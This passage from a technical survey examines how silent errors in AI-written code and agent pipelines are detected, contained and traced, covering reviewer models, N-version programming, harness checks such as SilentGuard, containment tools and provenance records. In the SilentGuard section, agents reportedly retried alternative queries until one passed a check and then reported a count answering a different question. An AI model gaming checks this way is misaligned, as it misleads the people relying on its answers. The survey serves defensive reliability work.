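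Static and interactive checks caught different faults. In 13 scenarios where the code was still wrong after ordinary testing, static checks led to successful repairs in 4, interactive checks in 5, and both together in 8. The added testing and repair increased the average time per scenario from 51 to 95 seconds, which is acceptable before release. The main limitation is that every generated program was tested against the same retailer program, so one that passed might still respond badly to a different partner. Short trials can also miss errors that appear only at untested order sizes.

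The importer could apply the same idea by disconnecting the tariff server and running the whole pipeline on a test order. Suppose a developer has corrected `tariff_rate` so that it returns `None` after a failure. The function now passes its own tests, but the cost-table program might convert `None` to 0 before the optimiser reads it. Only a test that runs both programs together would reveal this error.

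### Review by a second model

Review might catch missing requirements, because a reviewer can compare the code with the original request. Li and Hai gave several language models 132 faulty optimisation models and 60 correct ones, and asked them to judge each one.

| Method | Faulty models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound battery | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
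| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The strongest reviewer found nearly twice as many faulty models as the battery did. Excluding the two error types that the battery can't detect, the battery flagged only one faulty model that this reviewer missed. The battery's advantage is that each flag is a proof, given the right roles, and identifies the number involved. The language model reviewers gave only opinions, and they expressed as much confidence in their false objections as in their correct ones. A company could therefore act on the battery's flags immediately and have a person check the reviewer's objections.

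How well a model reviews code depends heavily on what it is asked. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog experiment with 3,000 trials, had five models write code for ten common tasks and then review it. The models noticed the critical production failure in 13% of open-ended reviews, but every time they were asked a specific question about it. In one task, a model wrote a function that loaded an entire database table into memory, then praised the function in its review for reading one row at a time. When asked about 500 million rows, it calculated that the server would run out of memory.

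The specific questions revealed much of the answer, so the 100% doesn't show how well the models find faults unaided. A team can still reuse such questions, since "What does this function return if the tariff table fails to load?" applies to any function with an outside dependency. The models were also better at finding faults visible in the code than ones that depend on how a company runs it, and one self-review listed silent exceptions as a problem. These results are more favourable than Parris's small comparison, in which a model missed most of the failures that the AIRA scanner flagged.

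Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

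Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is their average correlation. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, a significant difference disappeared once they accounted for shared errors.

Choosing a different kind of reviewer doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of model built for judging. None of these three studies focused on error handling, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

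### Writing the program more than once

Another way to check a program's output is to have several programmers or models write the same program independently and compare the results. Engineers call this N-version programming, and its value depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

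The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as 0.

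Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming gives less protection than it would if the versions failed independently. They did not conclude that it is useless, and they cautioned that their result might not extend to other problems. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

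Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-case trial, at least two programs failed on each of 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

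Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. Nearly a third of the possible groups still failed on at least one case, and the worst group failed on 419.

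Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs raised average reliability on contest problems from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Silent failures also tend to occur under unusual conditions, so voting may be less effective at catching them.

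Neither study tested what happens when an outside service fails. If five models all write a tariff lookup that returns 0 when the server is down, a vote among them will accept the 0. Comparing versions is more useful for detecting disagreements than for choosing an answer by vote. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected when its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its programs disagreed. The importer could hold an order when two cost calculations differ, but this too would miss errors that both share.

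### What a proof settles

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody has tested. Zhang and colleagues use a solver to search for a plan that the written formulas for an optimisation problem allow but the code forbids, or the reverse. If the formulas limit supplier A to 5,000 units and the code omits the limit, the solver can return an order for 6,000 as a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, the formulas and the code allow exactly the same plans for that set of data. A further search checks whether they also rank those plans in the same order.

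When the formulas and code disagree, *ORSMT* rebuilds one from the other and checks them again. This raised the share of outputs with matching formulas and code from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share that both matched and gave the expected answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. So in nearly half of all outputs, the formulas and code matched but didn't give the expected answer. Some of those expected answers may be wrong, but the main reason is that proving the formulas and code agree can't reveal a requirement missing from both.

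*ORSMT* can also check a model against individual requirements from the original text, but a person or program must first translate each one into logic. A mistranslated requirement leads to a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the system leaves untranslated requirements undecided.

The tariff function shows how easily a specification can allow a silent error. A developer might ask for proof that `tariff_rate` always returns a number of at least 0 and never stops the program. If the table contains only valid rates, the function meets that specification because its handler returns 0 after any ordinary error. A useful specification would also state what the function must do when the table is unavailable. Even then, the proof would cover only the code, so it could not show that tonight's table contains the right rates.

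## Catching and containing errors at run time

Even a complete proof about the code can't show whether tonight's tariff table is right, so the importer also needs checks that run with the pipeline. Companies usually monitor uptime (the share of time a service responds), the error rate (the share of requests that end in an error) and latency (how long requests take). All three can look normal while `tariff_rate` returns 0. The function still responds, and its handler discards the exception, so the monitoring software doesn't count an error. Latency rises if the function waits for a server that never responds, but a misspelt name or a renumbered product causes no delay.

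Standard safeguards often miss wrong data when the request itself succeeds. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* describes two safeguards around a personal health-data agent. A probe regularly checks whether the program is responding, and other software stops calling a service if 10% of requests fail within 30 seconds. Neither would react to a wrong step count that arrives with a success status code. The agent's activity tool also returns the same "data not found" message for every failed request, so the agent can't tell a server fault from a day with no exercise.

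### Signals that can reveal a wrong value

To find silent failures, monitoring has to examine the values themselves.

| What to watch | In the importer's pipeline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value ranges | Tariffs below 0% or above the highest official rate | A fallback of 0, which lies inside the range |
| Missing-data rates | The share of suppliers with a blank or zero rate | One failed lookup among many |
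| Freshness | The age of the tariff table | A new table with wrong rates |
| Totals that must reconcile | Planned duty against a customs broker's estimate | An error that both figures share |
| Outcomes in the world | Planned duty against the customs bill | An error that made the importer reject a supplier |

A lower alert threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. Suppose that 30 of the importer's 100 suppliers normally sell duty-free goods. An alert set at 40 zero rates would catch an outage of the tariff server, when all 100 rates become 0, but would miss a single failed lookup, which raises the number only to 31. An alert set at 31 would catch the failed lookup, but it would also fire whenever the importer added a supplier of duty-free goods.

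Reconciling totals helps only if the figures are independent. For example, if a program calculates the wrong import duty on a shipment of pumps and adds it to the price and freight, the total will still match the sum of its parts. The customs bill is an independent figure, but it arrives after the pumps have shipped. Before then, someone can read a sample of the output, which is how people found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study.

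### SilentGuard and the count that has to add up

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (November 2026) introduces SilentGuard, a set of checks that the harness runs on each tool result before the agent can rely on it. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and the drug company Genentech, first surveyed 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query databases of genes, papers and similar records. They sent each API requests that contained plausible mistakes.

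Ten of the 15 APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status code. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, 691 times the correct number. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, with no error. Three dropped a filter because its value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently on at least one mistake. The survey found such faults in many services, but because the researchers chose the mistakes, it does not show how often agents run into them.

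SilentGuard's main check relies on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. On a service that works correctly,

count(tumour and passed) + count(tumour and not passed) = count(tumour)

90 + 30 = 120

Suppose the server ignores the quality-control condition. An agent queries the number of tumour samples that passed, and the server returns 120. The harness then sends the other two queries itself, and the server returns 120 for both because it also ignores "not passed". Since 120 + 120 does not equal 120, at least one of the three answers must be wrong. The check detects this fault without needing the correct answer, which is 90. A server that never reports more than five records also fails the check, because 5 + 5 does not equal 5.

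The harness repeats the test for every condition in the query, which takes two extra queries per condition. If a count fails the test, the harness sends the request again. If the count fails a second time, the harness removes it from the result and returns the reason to the agent. The harness then accepts only a count that has passed the test. After rejecting two answers that don't meet this requirement, the harness reports that the count cannot be determined.

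### Why warnings were not enough

The researchers compared several responses to a failed check, using the seven open models and the catalogue tasks in which the server returns only a number.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a silent fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
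| Warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% | 84.9% |

The agents had detected the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They seem to have treated a number as the only acceptable reply, since a short instruction allowing "cannot be determined" changed the result so much. Without a failed check, the same instruction had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

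Blocking suspicious results without good evidence didn't work either. When a language model judged each result without seeing the extra queries and the harness blocked the ones it flagged, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. Showing the same model the extra queries, with the blocking unchanged, reduced this to 6.1%.

The harness also has to hide the failed count. In a version that accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, the open models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs. In about half of these runs, they tried different queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question. The three GPT-5.6 models were wrong in 33.9% of runs with this version, but in at most 1.4% with the full system.

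### What SilentGuard gives up

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Among runs with a silent fault, about 96% ended without a count, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers came from one type of fault that broke the harness's own "not" queries but left the requested count intact.

The trade-off depends on how often services fail. If a quarter of runs had a silent fault, SilentGuard would reduce the share of tasks that agents answer from 90% to 67%, and the share of those answers that are wrong from 24.6% to 3.3%. That is worthwhile for a purchasing agent that can ask a person, but less so for a service that has to reply immediately.

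Some faults also leave the total unchanged. Suppose five of the 30 samples that failed quality control have the status "pass-revoked", and the server counts any status that begins with "pass" as passed. It returns 95 passed and 25 not passed. The sum is still 120, so the check accepts the wrong count. On six types of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the design, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

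The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness recalculates a failed count using a different method. On the original faults, this produced 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. On 216 tasks with the later faults, it returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified, which arguably makes those 49 worse than ordinary wrong answers.

Recovery was much better when a service published a list of permitted filters. On nine real databases with slightly wrong documentation, the harness could reject a misnamed filter before sending the query and show the agent the permitted names. Wrong answers from the open models fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. This check worked just as well without the rest of SilentGuard.

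Another simple approach is to repeat every call, which works if the fault clears quickly. Agents completed 60.4% of ToolMaze tasks with a one-time fault when every call was repeated, and 47.6% with SilentGuard. On the catalogue tasks, where the fault persisted, repetition left 74.4% of answers wrong. It also repeated actions such as bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per ToolMaze run, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard.

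### Checks learned from normal results

The output of many tools contains no such arithmetic to test. The researchers classified 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and found an exact check for 61, but for only 5 of the 16 that look up a single item, as the tariff function does.

*Outcome Monitors* takes its rules from past results instead. Its software records patterns that held in every normal example, such as a field being present, one date coming before another, or a price being above zero. It does this without a language model, and derived 15,041 rules from 400 fault-free workflows in under two seconds. Such rules can be wrong. If the three tariffs in the examples were 5%, 8% and 12%, the software could derive the rule that tariffs are always positive. It would then flag the fallback of 0, but would also wrongly flag every duty-free product.

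When a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent still sees the result and decides what to do. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of tools seems to account for the gain, because agents did no better with notes that lacked it than with no notes. An agent can act on a warning more easily when it has an alternative to the faulty service.

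On the same benchmark, the rules flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of normal ones. Detection fell to about 46% when someone who had not seen the rules wrote faults based on Wu's production incidents. In that test, the rules caught 83% of errors in structured values such as numbers and 22% of errors inside plausible text. On SilentGuard's catalogue tasks, the learned rules fired in only 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free ones, because a wrong count looks like any other number.

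### Nine real errors among 109 flags

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most results in a working system are correct. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 results are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of wrong results and mistakenly flags 1% of correct ones. It raises 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990). Of the 109 flags, only 8% are right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *rw* / (*rw* + *f*(1 − *w*))

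where *w* is the share of results that are wrong, *r* is the share of wrong results that the detector flags (its recall), and *f* is the share of correct results that it flags. The table applies the measured rates to the same 10,000 results.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | Flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome Monitors, ToolMaze faults | 79.6% | 1.39% | 147 | 8 |
| Outcome Monitors, incident-based faults | 46.1% | 1.39% | 143 | 5 |
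| Earlier check of field names and types only | 55% | 18% | 1,804 | 5 or 6 |
| Language-model judge shown SilentGuard's extra queries | 82.4% | 13.9% | 1,397 | 8 |
| SilentGuard's exact count check, later faults | 60% | 0% | 6 | 6 |

The rates come from different tests, so the table isn't a ranking. The exact check misses more errors than some of the others, but a harness can act on its flags automatically. A buyer who had to read 147 warnings to find 8 errors would probably stop reading them. Learned rules are more useful when responding to a warning takes little work, such as comparing the tariff with a second source.

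The 0% false-alarm rate is a mathematical result that assumes every record either meets a condition or fails it, and that the data doesn't change between queries. If five of the 120 tumour samples had no recorded quality status, a correct service could return counts of 90 and 25, which add up to 115 instead of 120, and the check would raise a false alarm. The identity held in all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. Even a rate of 0.1% would add 10 false flags to the 6 correct ones.

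Detectors look better in tests than they would in normal operation because tests usually contain far more faults. If 1,000 of the 10,000 results were wrong, Outcome Monitors would raise 921 flags at the rates it achieved on ToolMaze, and 86% of them would be correct. Its developers found no net effect on fault-free tasks, where the notes rescued five runs and harmed five. By their most pessimistic estimate, the notes would do more good than harm only if more than about a third of tasks had a fault.

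SilentGuard withholds a result that breaks a learned rule only if the rule's estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less. Otherwise, it issues a warning. It estimates the rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of normal examples in which the rule held, so withholding a result requires at least 98 examples. None of the learned rules in the tests had that many, so they only triggered warnings.

### Verification loops

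Some systems check every result and send suspected errors back for correction. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) studies such a loop in Leni, a commercial AI analyst, on 400 spreadsheet tasks. A large model edits the spreadsheet, and a separate program recalculates the formulas. A small model then compares the new values with the request. If something looks wrong, the large model tries to fix it.

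On 397 tasks, the loop flagged 8 spreadsheets, all of which had errors, and repaired 6 of them. It approved another 32 that were wrong, so it caught 20% of the errors. The repairs raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. Leni scored 11 points higher than its underlying model alone, but 9.5 of those points came from prompts and other supporting software. When the large model checked its own work in a single further run, the number of repaired tasks fell from 6 to 2. Dastidar works for the company that makes Leni, and nobody outside the company has repeated the tests.

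The paper also gives a formula for when a loop does more harm than good. If *p* is the chance that a result is right before checking, the chance afterwards is

*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Here *c* is the share of errors that the checker catches, *r* is the share of caught errors that the system repairs, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *b* is the chance that a needless correction damages a good result. Suppose 10 of 10,000 results are wrong and the false-alarm rate is 1%. With Leni's catch and repair rates, the loop would repair 1.5 errors on average and needlessly correct about 100 good results. It would lower accuracy if more than 1.5% of those needless corrections did damage. Leni's checker raised no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

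A checker also needs reliable information to compare with the result. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a language model that directed work between agents reduced the spread of planted errors by a factor of about 5.5 in the longest pipelines. The researchers attribute most of this benefit to having given the model the correct earlier value.

### Stopping an error that has already spread

By the time a check finds an error, other components may already have used it. Xie and colleagues found that detecting a false claim did not reliably contain it unless the system also undid or isolated the affected work.

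Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, compared ways of doing this in a smart-home system. A planning agent supplied a faulty schedule, an assistant read it and began to control a lamp, and a separate agent ran other devices without using the schedule. An alert arrived 15 seconds after the assistant started work. Airlock records what each agent has read, so it can trace which work depends on the faulty schedule and stop only that work. The table gives averages for what happened after the alert.

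| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers based on the faulty schedule | Unaffected device commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the assistant's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, stop all affected work | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, block only harmful actions | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule did nothing because the assistant had already read it. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, blocking it prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. Airlock's default setting did no better in this test than stopping the assistant's team. Across the paper's tests, however, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work without repeating it than other methods that blocked every faulty action.

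The response must also be fast enough to prevent harm. A stop signal to the busiest computer could take 2.3 seconds, and the first lamp command that the system could still prevent came 7.6 seconds after the alert. Moonwell's monitoring reacted within minutes, but by then traders' bots were already seizing collateral. Airlock can raise an alert itself when an agent exceeds its permissions or resource limits, but a plausible wrong value usually violates neither, so another check has to detect it first.

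### Limiting the damage before anyone knows

Some measures reduce the damage from errors that no check has caught, though each costs speed or availability.

**Staged release** gives a new version of the code a small share of the work first. The importer might use a new tariff function for five suppliers and compare its results with the old function's. This delays improvements and means running two versions for a time. A short trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one result in 1,000, a trial with 500 results has a 39% chance of producing a faulty result, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 results.

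**Action limits** cap what a program can do without approval. Velida's agent can make at most 100 calls a minute and request no more than a year of data at once. Such limits control runaway costs but wouldn't stop one bad order. The importer could instead require approval when a plan moves more than a fifth of an order to a new supplier. That rule would have held the order for 1,000 hose connectors that went to supplier C, but it would also delay some real bargains.

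**Circuit breakers** stop calls to a component after repeated failures. In Velida's worked example, one prevents an agent from spending about $2 on futile retries when a service returns visible errors. To catch silent failures, a breaker must also count failed value checks. Suppose a nightly check of 100 tariffs has a 1% false-alarm rate for each tariff. A breaker that opens after one flag would stop the pipeline needlessly on about 63% of nights. A breaker that opens after ten flags would almost never stop it needlessly and would still open during a server outage, but a single wrong tariff would not trigger it.

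**Delays** before irreversible steps give other checks time to work. Holding orders until morning does the importer little harm unless a supplier runs out of stock. The delay has to apply to the risky action, not to its correction. At Moonwell, a mandatory waiting period kept the team from fixing the price while losses grew. Some failures in Wu's study stayed hidden for weeks, much longer than any business would hold an order.

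**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier state. It can restore yesterday's tariff table but can't recall a shipment or a payment. It also discards good work done since the last saved state. Zhan and colleagues found that the controls built into two common agent systems, A2A and LangGraph, either contained at most a third of faults or saved at most 16% of work from being redone.

### Breaking the system on purpose

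A monitor that never raises an alert may be broken, as Wu discovered when a deliberate fault exposed 67 checks that had been running empty code. Engineers routinely inject faults into large distributed systems, a practice called chaos engineering. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, which applies this practice to groups of agents. It injects 15 types of fault, including lost information, wrong tool choices and blind trust in another agent's message. Designs in which agents returned to earlier work were more resilient than linear pipelines, which were very vulnerable.

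The importer could add an imaginary supplier whose tariff lookup always fails. Every night, the pipeline should raise an alert for that supplier and leave it out of the order. If no alert arrives, either the check or the alert system has stopped working. The test takes little effort, but the purchasing agent must have no way to place a real order with the imaginary supplier. Like any injected fault, it tests only one kind of failure.

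### Guidance on cascading failures

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists cascading failures among its top ten risks for AI agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the risk as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. Velida quotes the guidance's ten recommendations and applies them to the health-data agent.

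Several mainly address visible failures or security. They advise developers to plan for services becoming unavailable, isolate components, and give agents short-lived credentials. Others are more relevant to silent errors:

- Check high-risk outputs, or have a person review them, before other components receive them.
- Put limits and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the one that acts.
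- Compare an agent's decisions with its normal behaviour to detect gradual changes.
- Replay the past week's actions in an isolated copy of the system before giving agents more freedom.

Following the recommendations takes more than collecting data. Velida's agent already recorded how many tools it used in each conversation, but nobody had defined a normal number or set an alert. Velida judged a full replay system too expensive for a personal project.

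More than 100 experts contributed to OWASP's list. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security documents real incidents, where the previous year's edition listed plausible threats. These incidents are good evidence that agents face the risks, but neither they nor the experts' agreement shows whether following the guidance reduces failures, or by how much. The tests of SilentGuard, Outcome Monitors and Airlock do measure the effect of individual safeguards, though mostly on faults that researchers had planted.

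## Tracing a wrong result back to the code that produced it

If an error gets past every check, the importer may discover it only when the customs bill arrives. The importer then has to find the code that produced the wrong tariff, and every other order that relied on it. Both searches depend on provenance, the record of which code, data, model and person produced a given output. People use the word for four records, which different tools usually keep.

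| Record | What it holds | A question it alone can answer | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The person or model that wrote each part of the code | Which other functions came from the same AI conversation? | Commit co-author labels, Agent Trace |
| Build | The source code, tools and steps that produced an installed program | Which version of the source code is in the program on the server? | SLSA, in-toto |
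| Data lineage | The inputs and outputs of each run of a program | Which cost tables used last Tuesday's tariff data? | OpenLineage, W3C PROV |
| Agent activity | Prompts, messages, tool calls and their results | What had the agent read when it placed the order? | PROV-AGENT |

### Who or what wrote the code

Most developers store code in Git, which saves each set of changes as a "commit" with its author's name. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed a line. As the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. A co-author label at the end of the commit's description can name an AI tool, as it did in the Moonwell case. But the label applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the tool wrote. Developers can delete or omit the label, so its absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the code.

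*Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification from the coding-tool maker Cursor, is more precise. For each range of lines, it can record the type of contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown), the model, and a link to the conversation that produced the code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the specification's supporters. Cursor published an early version, 0.1.0, as a request for comments in January 2026, and the specification's status had not changed by late November.

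Many of the details that would make a record useful are optional. A record can be valid if it shows only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without identifying the model, the conversation or the commit. Line numbers refer to the file as it stood at one commit, so without that commit they may point to the wrong lines after the next edit. The specification doesn't define where to store the records, or what should happen to them when developers reorganise a project's history. It also excludes judgements of quality, so a complete record for `tariff_rate` would identify the model that wrote it but would not flag the handler that returns 0.

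A draft format by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines authorship information with a replayable record of the session, so an investigator could see which lines an agent wrote and how it came to write them.

### From source code to a stored value

The code in Git isn't always the code that ran. A build turns source code into the package that a company installs, and a server may still be running last month's package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for recording which source code and build system produced a package, and its higher levels require stronger protection against tampering. SLSA records commonly use in-toto's format for signed statements about each step in producing software. Both are mainly security measures, so a valid signature can show that a package came from the stated source code, but that code may still contain the faulty handler.

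Each time a job runs, it can use OpenLineage to report an identifier for the run and the datasets it read and wrote. These reports usually cover whole tables or columns, so they could show that a cost table used the output of the tariff lookup, but not that supplier C's rate was a fallback. The importer would have to store more detail with each row to show that.

W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is more general. It describes entities (such as a cost table), the activities that used or produced them, and the "agents" responsible, which can be people, organisations or programs. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends this standard to AI agents. It links their prompts, responses and decisions to the surrounding data and programs, and comes with open-source software that captures these records in near real time.

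The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a record of a tool call should contain: the tool, the format of its inputs, the values passed to it, the result, and whatever later used that result. A recall depends most on the record of later uses, which is probably the hardest part to capture because those uses haven't happened when the call ends.

### Recalling the affected orders

Suppose that the tariff function has been running for 60 nights when a customs bill includes $4 of duty per hose connector that the plan left out. An investigator with all four records could work backwards from the order:

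1. The agent's activity record shows which plan it read, and that it placed the order without looking up the tariff again. Without this record, the investigator couldn't tell whether the plan named supplier C or the agent switched suppliers itself.
2. The data lineage leads from the plan to that night's cost table, and from there to a rate of 0 that `tariff_rate` returned. Without it, the error could be in the price, the freight charge, the tariff or the optimiser.
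3. The build record, together with a log of installations, identifies the version of the function that ran that night. Without it, the investigator might test the current version, which a developer may have repaired since, and conclude that the function works.
4. The authorship record leads to the conversation in which a developer asked for code that "must not crash". The same conversation produced two other functions with the same handler. Without this record, the investigator would have to search the company's whole code for similar faults.

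The investigator then works forwards from the faulty version to everything that used its output. The lineage identifies 60 cost tables and the plans based on them, and the activity records show any agents that called the function as a tool.

The next step is to find the false zeros. With 100 suppliers a night, the function returned 6,000 rates over 60 nights. If 30 of the suppliers sell duty-free goods, 1,800 of these rates should be 0. If 1% of lookups failed, about 42 of the other 4,200 rates will also be 0. The investigator can't use the provenance records to tell the 42 from the 1,800, because the handler discarded every error, so all 1,842 zeros have to be compared with the official tariffs for those dates. If the function had recorded its failures, the investigator would have only about 60 lookups to check, including 18 for duty-free goods.

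The importer can rerun the optimiser with the correct rates to see which orders would have gone elsewhere, since not every false 0 changed an order. It can then cancel the affected orders that haven't shipped. The recall will still miss any cost table that somebody pasted into a spreadsheet, because no program recorded the copy.

### How often AI finds the faulty step

Agents' activity records can be very long, so researchers have tested whether language models can search them for the source of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their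 initial labels. The best automated methods were 53.5% accurate at naming the responsible agent and 14.2% accurate at naming the exact step.

Accuracy had improved considerably by August 2026. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reported 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% in identifying the step. The software learns what successful runs look like, then picks out the 20% of steps in a failed run that look least normal. A language model receives only those steps and their immediate neighbours. Without this filter, the same method scored 62.5% and 41.9%.

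Recent models also do fairly well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the shorter Who&When runs, correctly identifying the step that caused the failure in 52.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer runs, with 39.3%. The percentages imply that the study tested only 28 of the longer runs, so one more correct answer would add 3.6 points. *ASCon* (2026) reports higher figures, 81.6% for identifying the responsible agent and 63.9% for identifying the step, but on different data.

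Errors are much harder to trace in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. In half of them, the original error occurred at least 48 steps before the end. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. Always naming the most common role for each source of tasks would have found the responsible role in 40.3%. The full test used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger models might do better. People found the task difficult too. Two annotators labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

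The faulty step can be hard to find because the later steps it causes often look worse. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link and then spent many steps trying to recover. A program that scores each step separately may flag the last failed attempt as the error. The paper's method traces suspicion back from each step to the earlier steps it relied on, and found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When runs and 34.5% of the longer ones. Silent failures are harder to trace because nothing looks wrong until their consequences appear.

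### What the scores measure

A high score for identifying the step where a run failed doesn't always reflect good diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In the paper's own test data, which came from simulated airline and shop customer service, most agents failed by giving up, and the labels marked the point where they stopped. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to look for a step that had made success impossible and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped, so no single step was decisive. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

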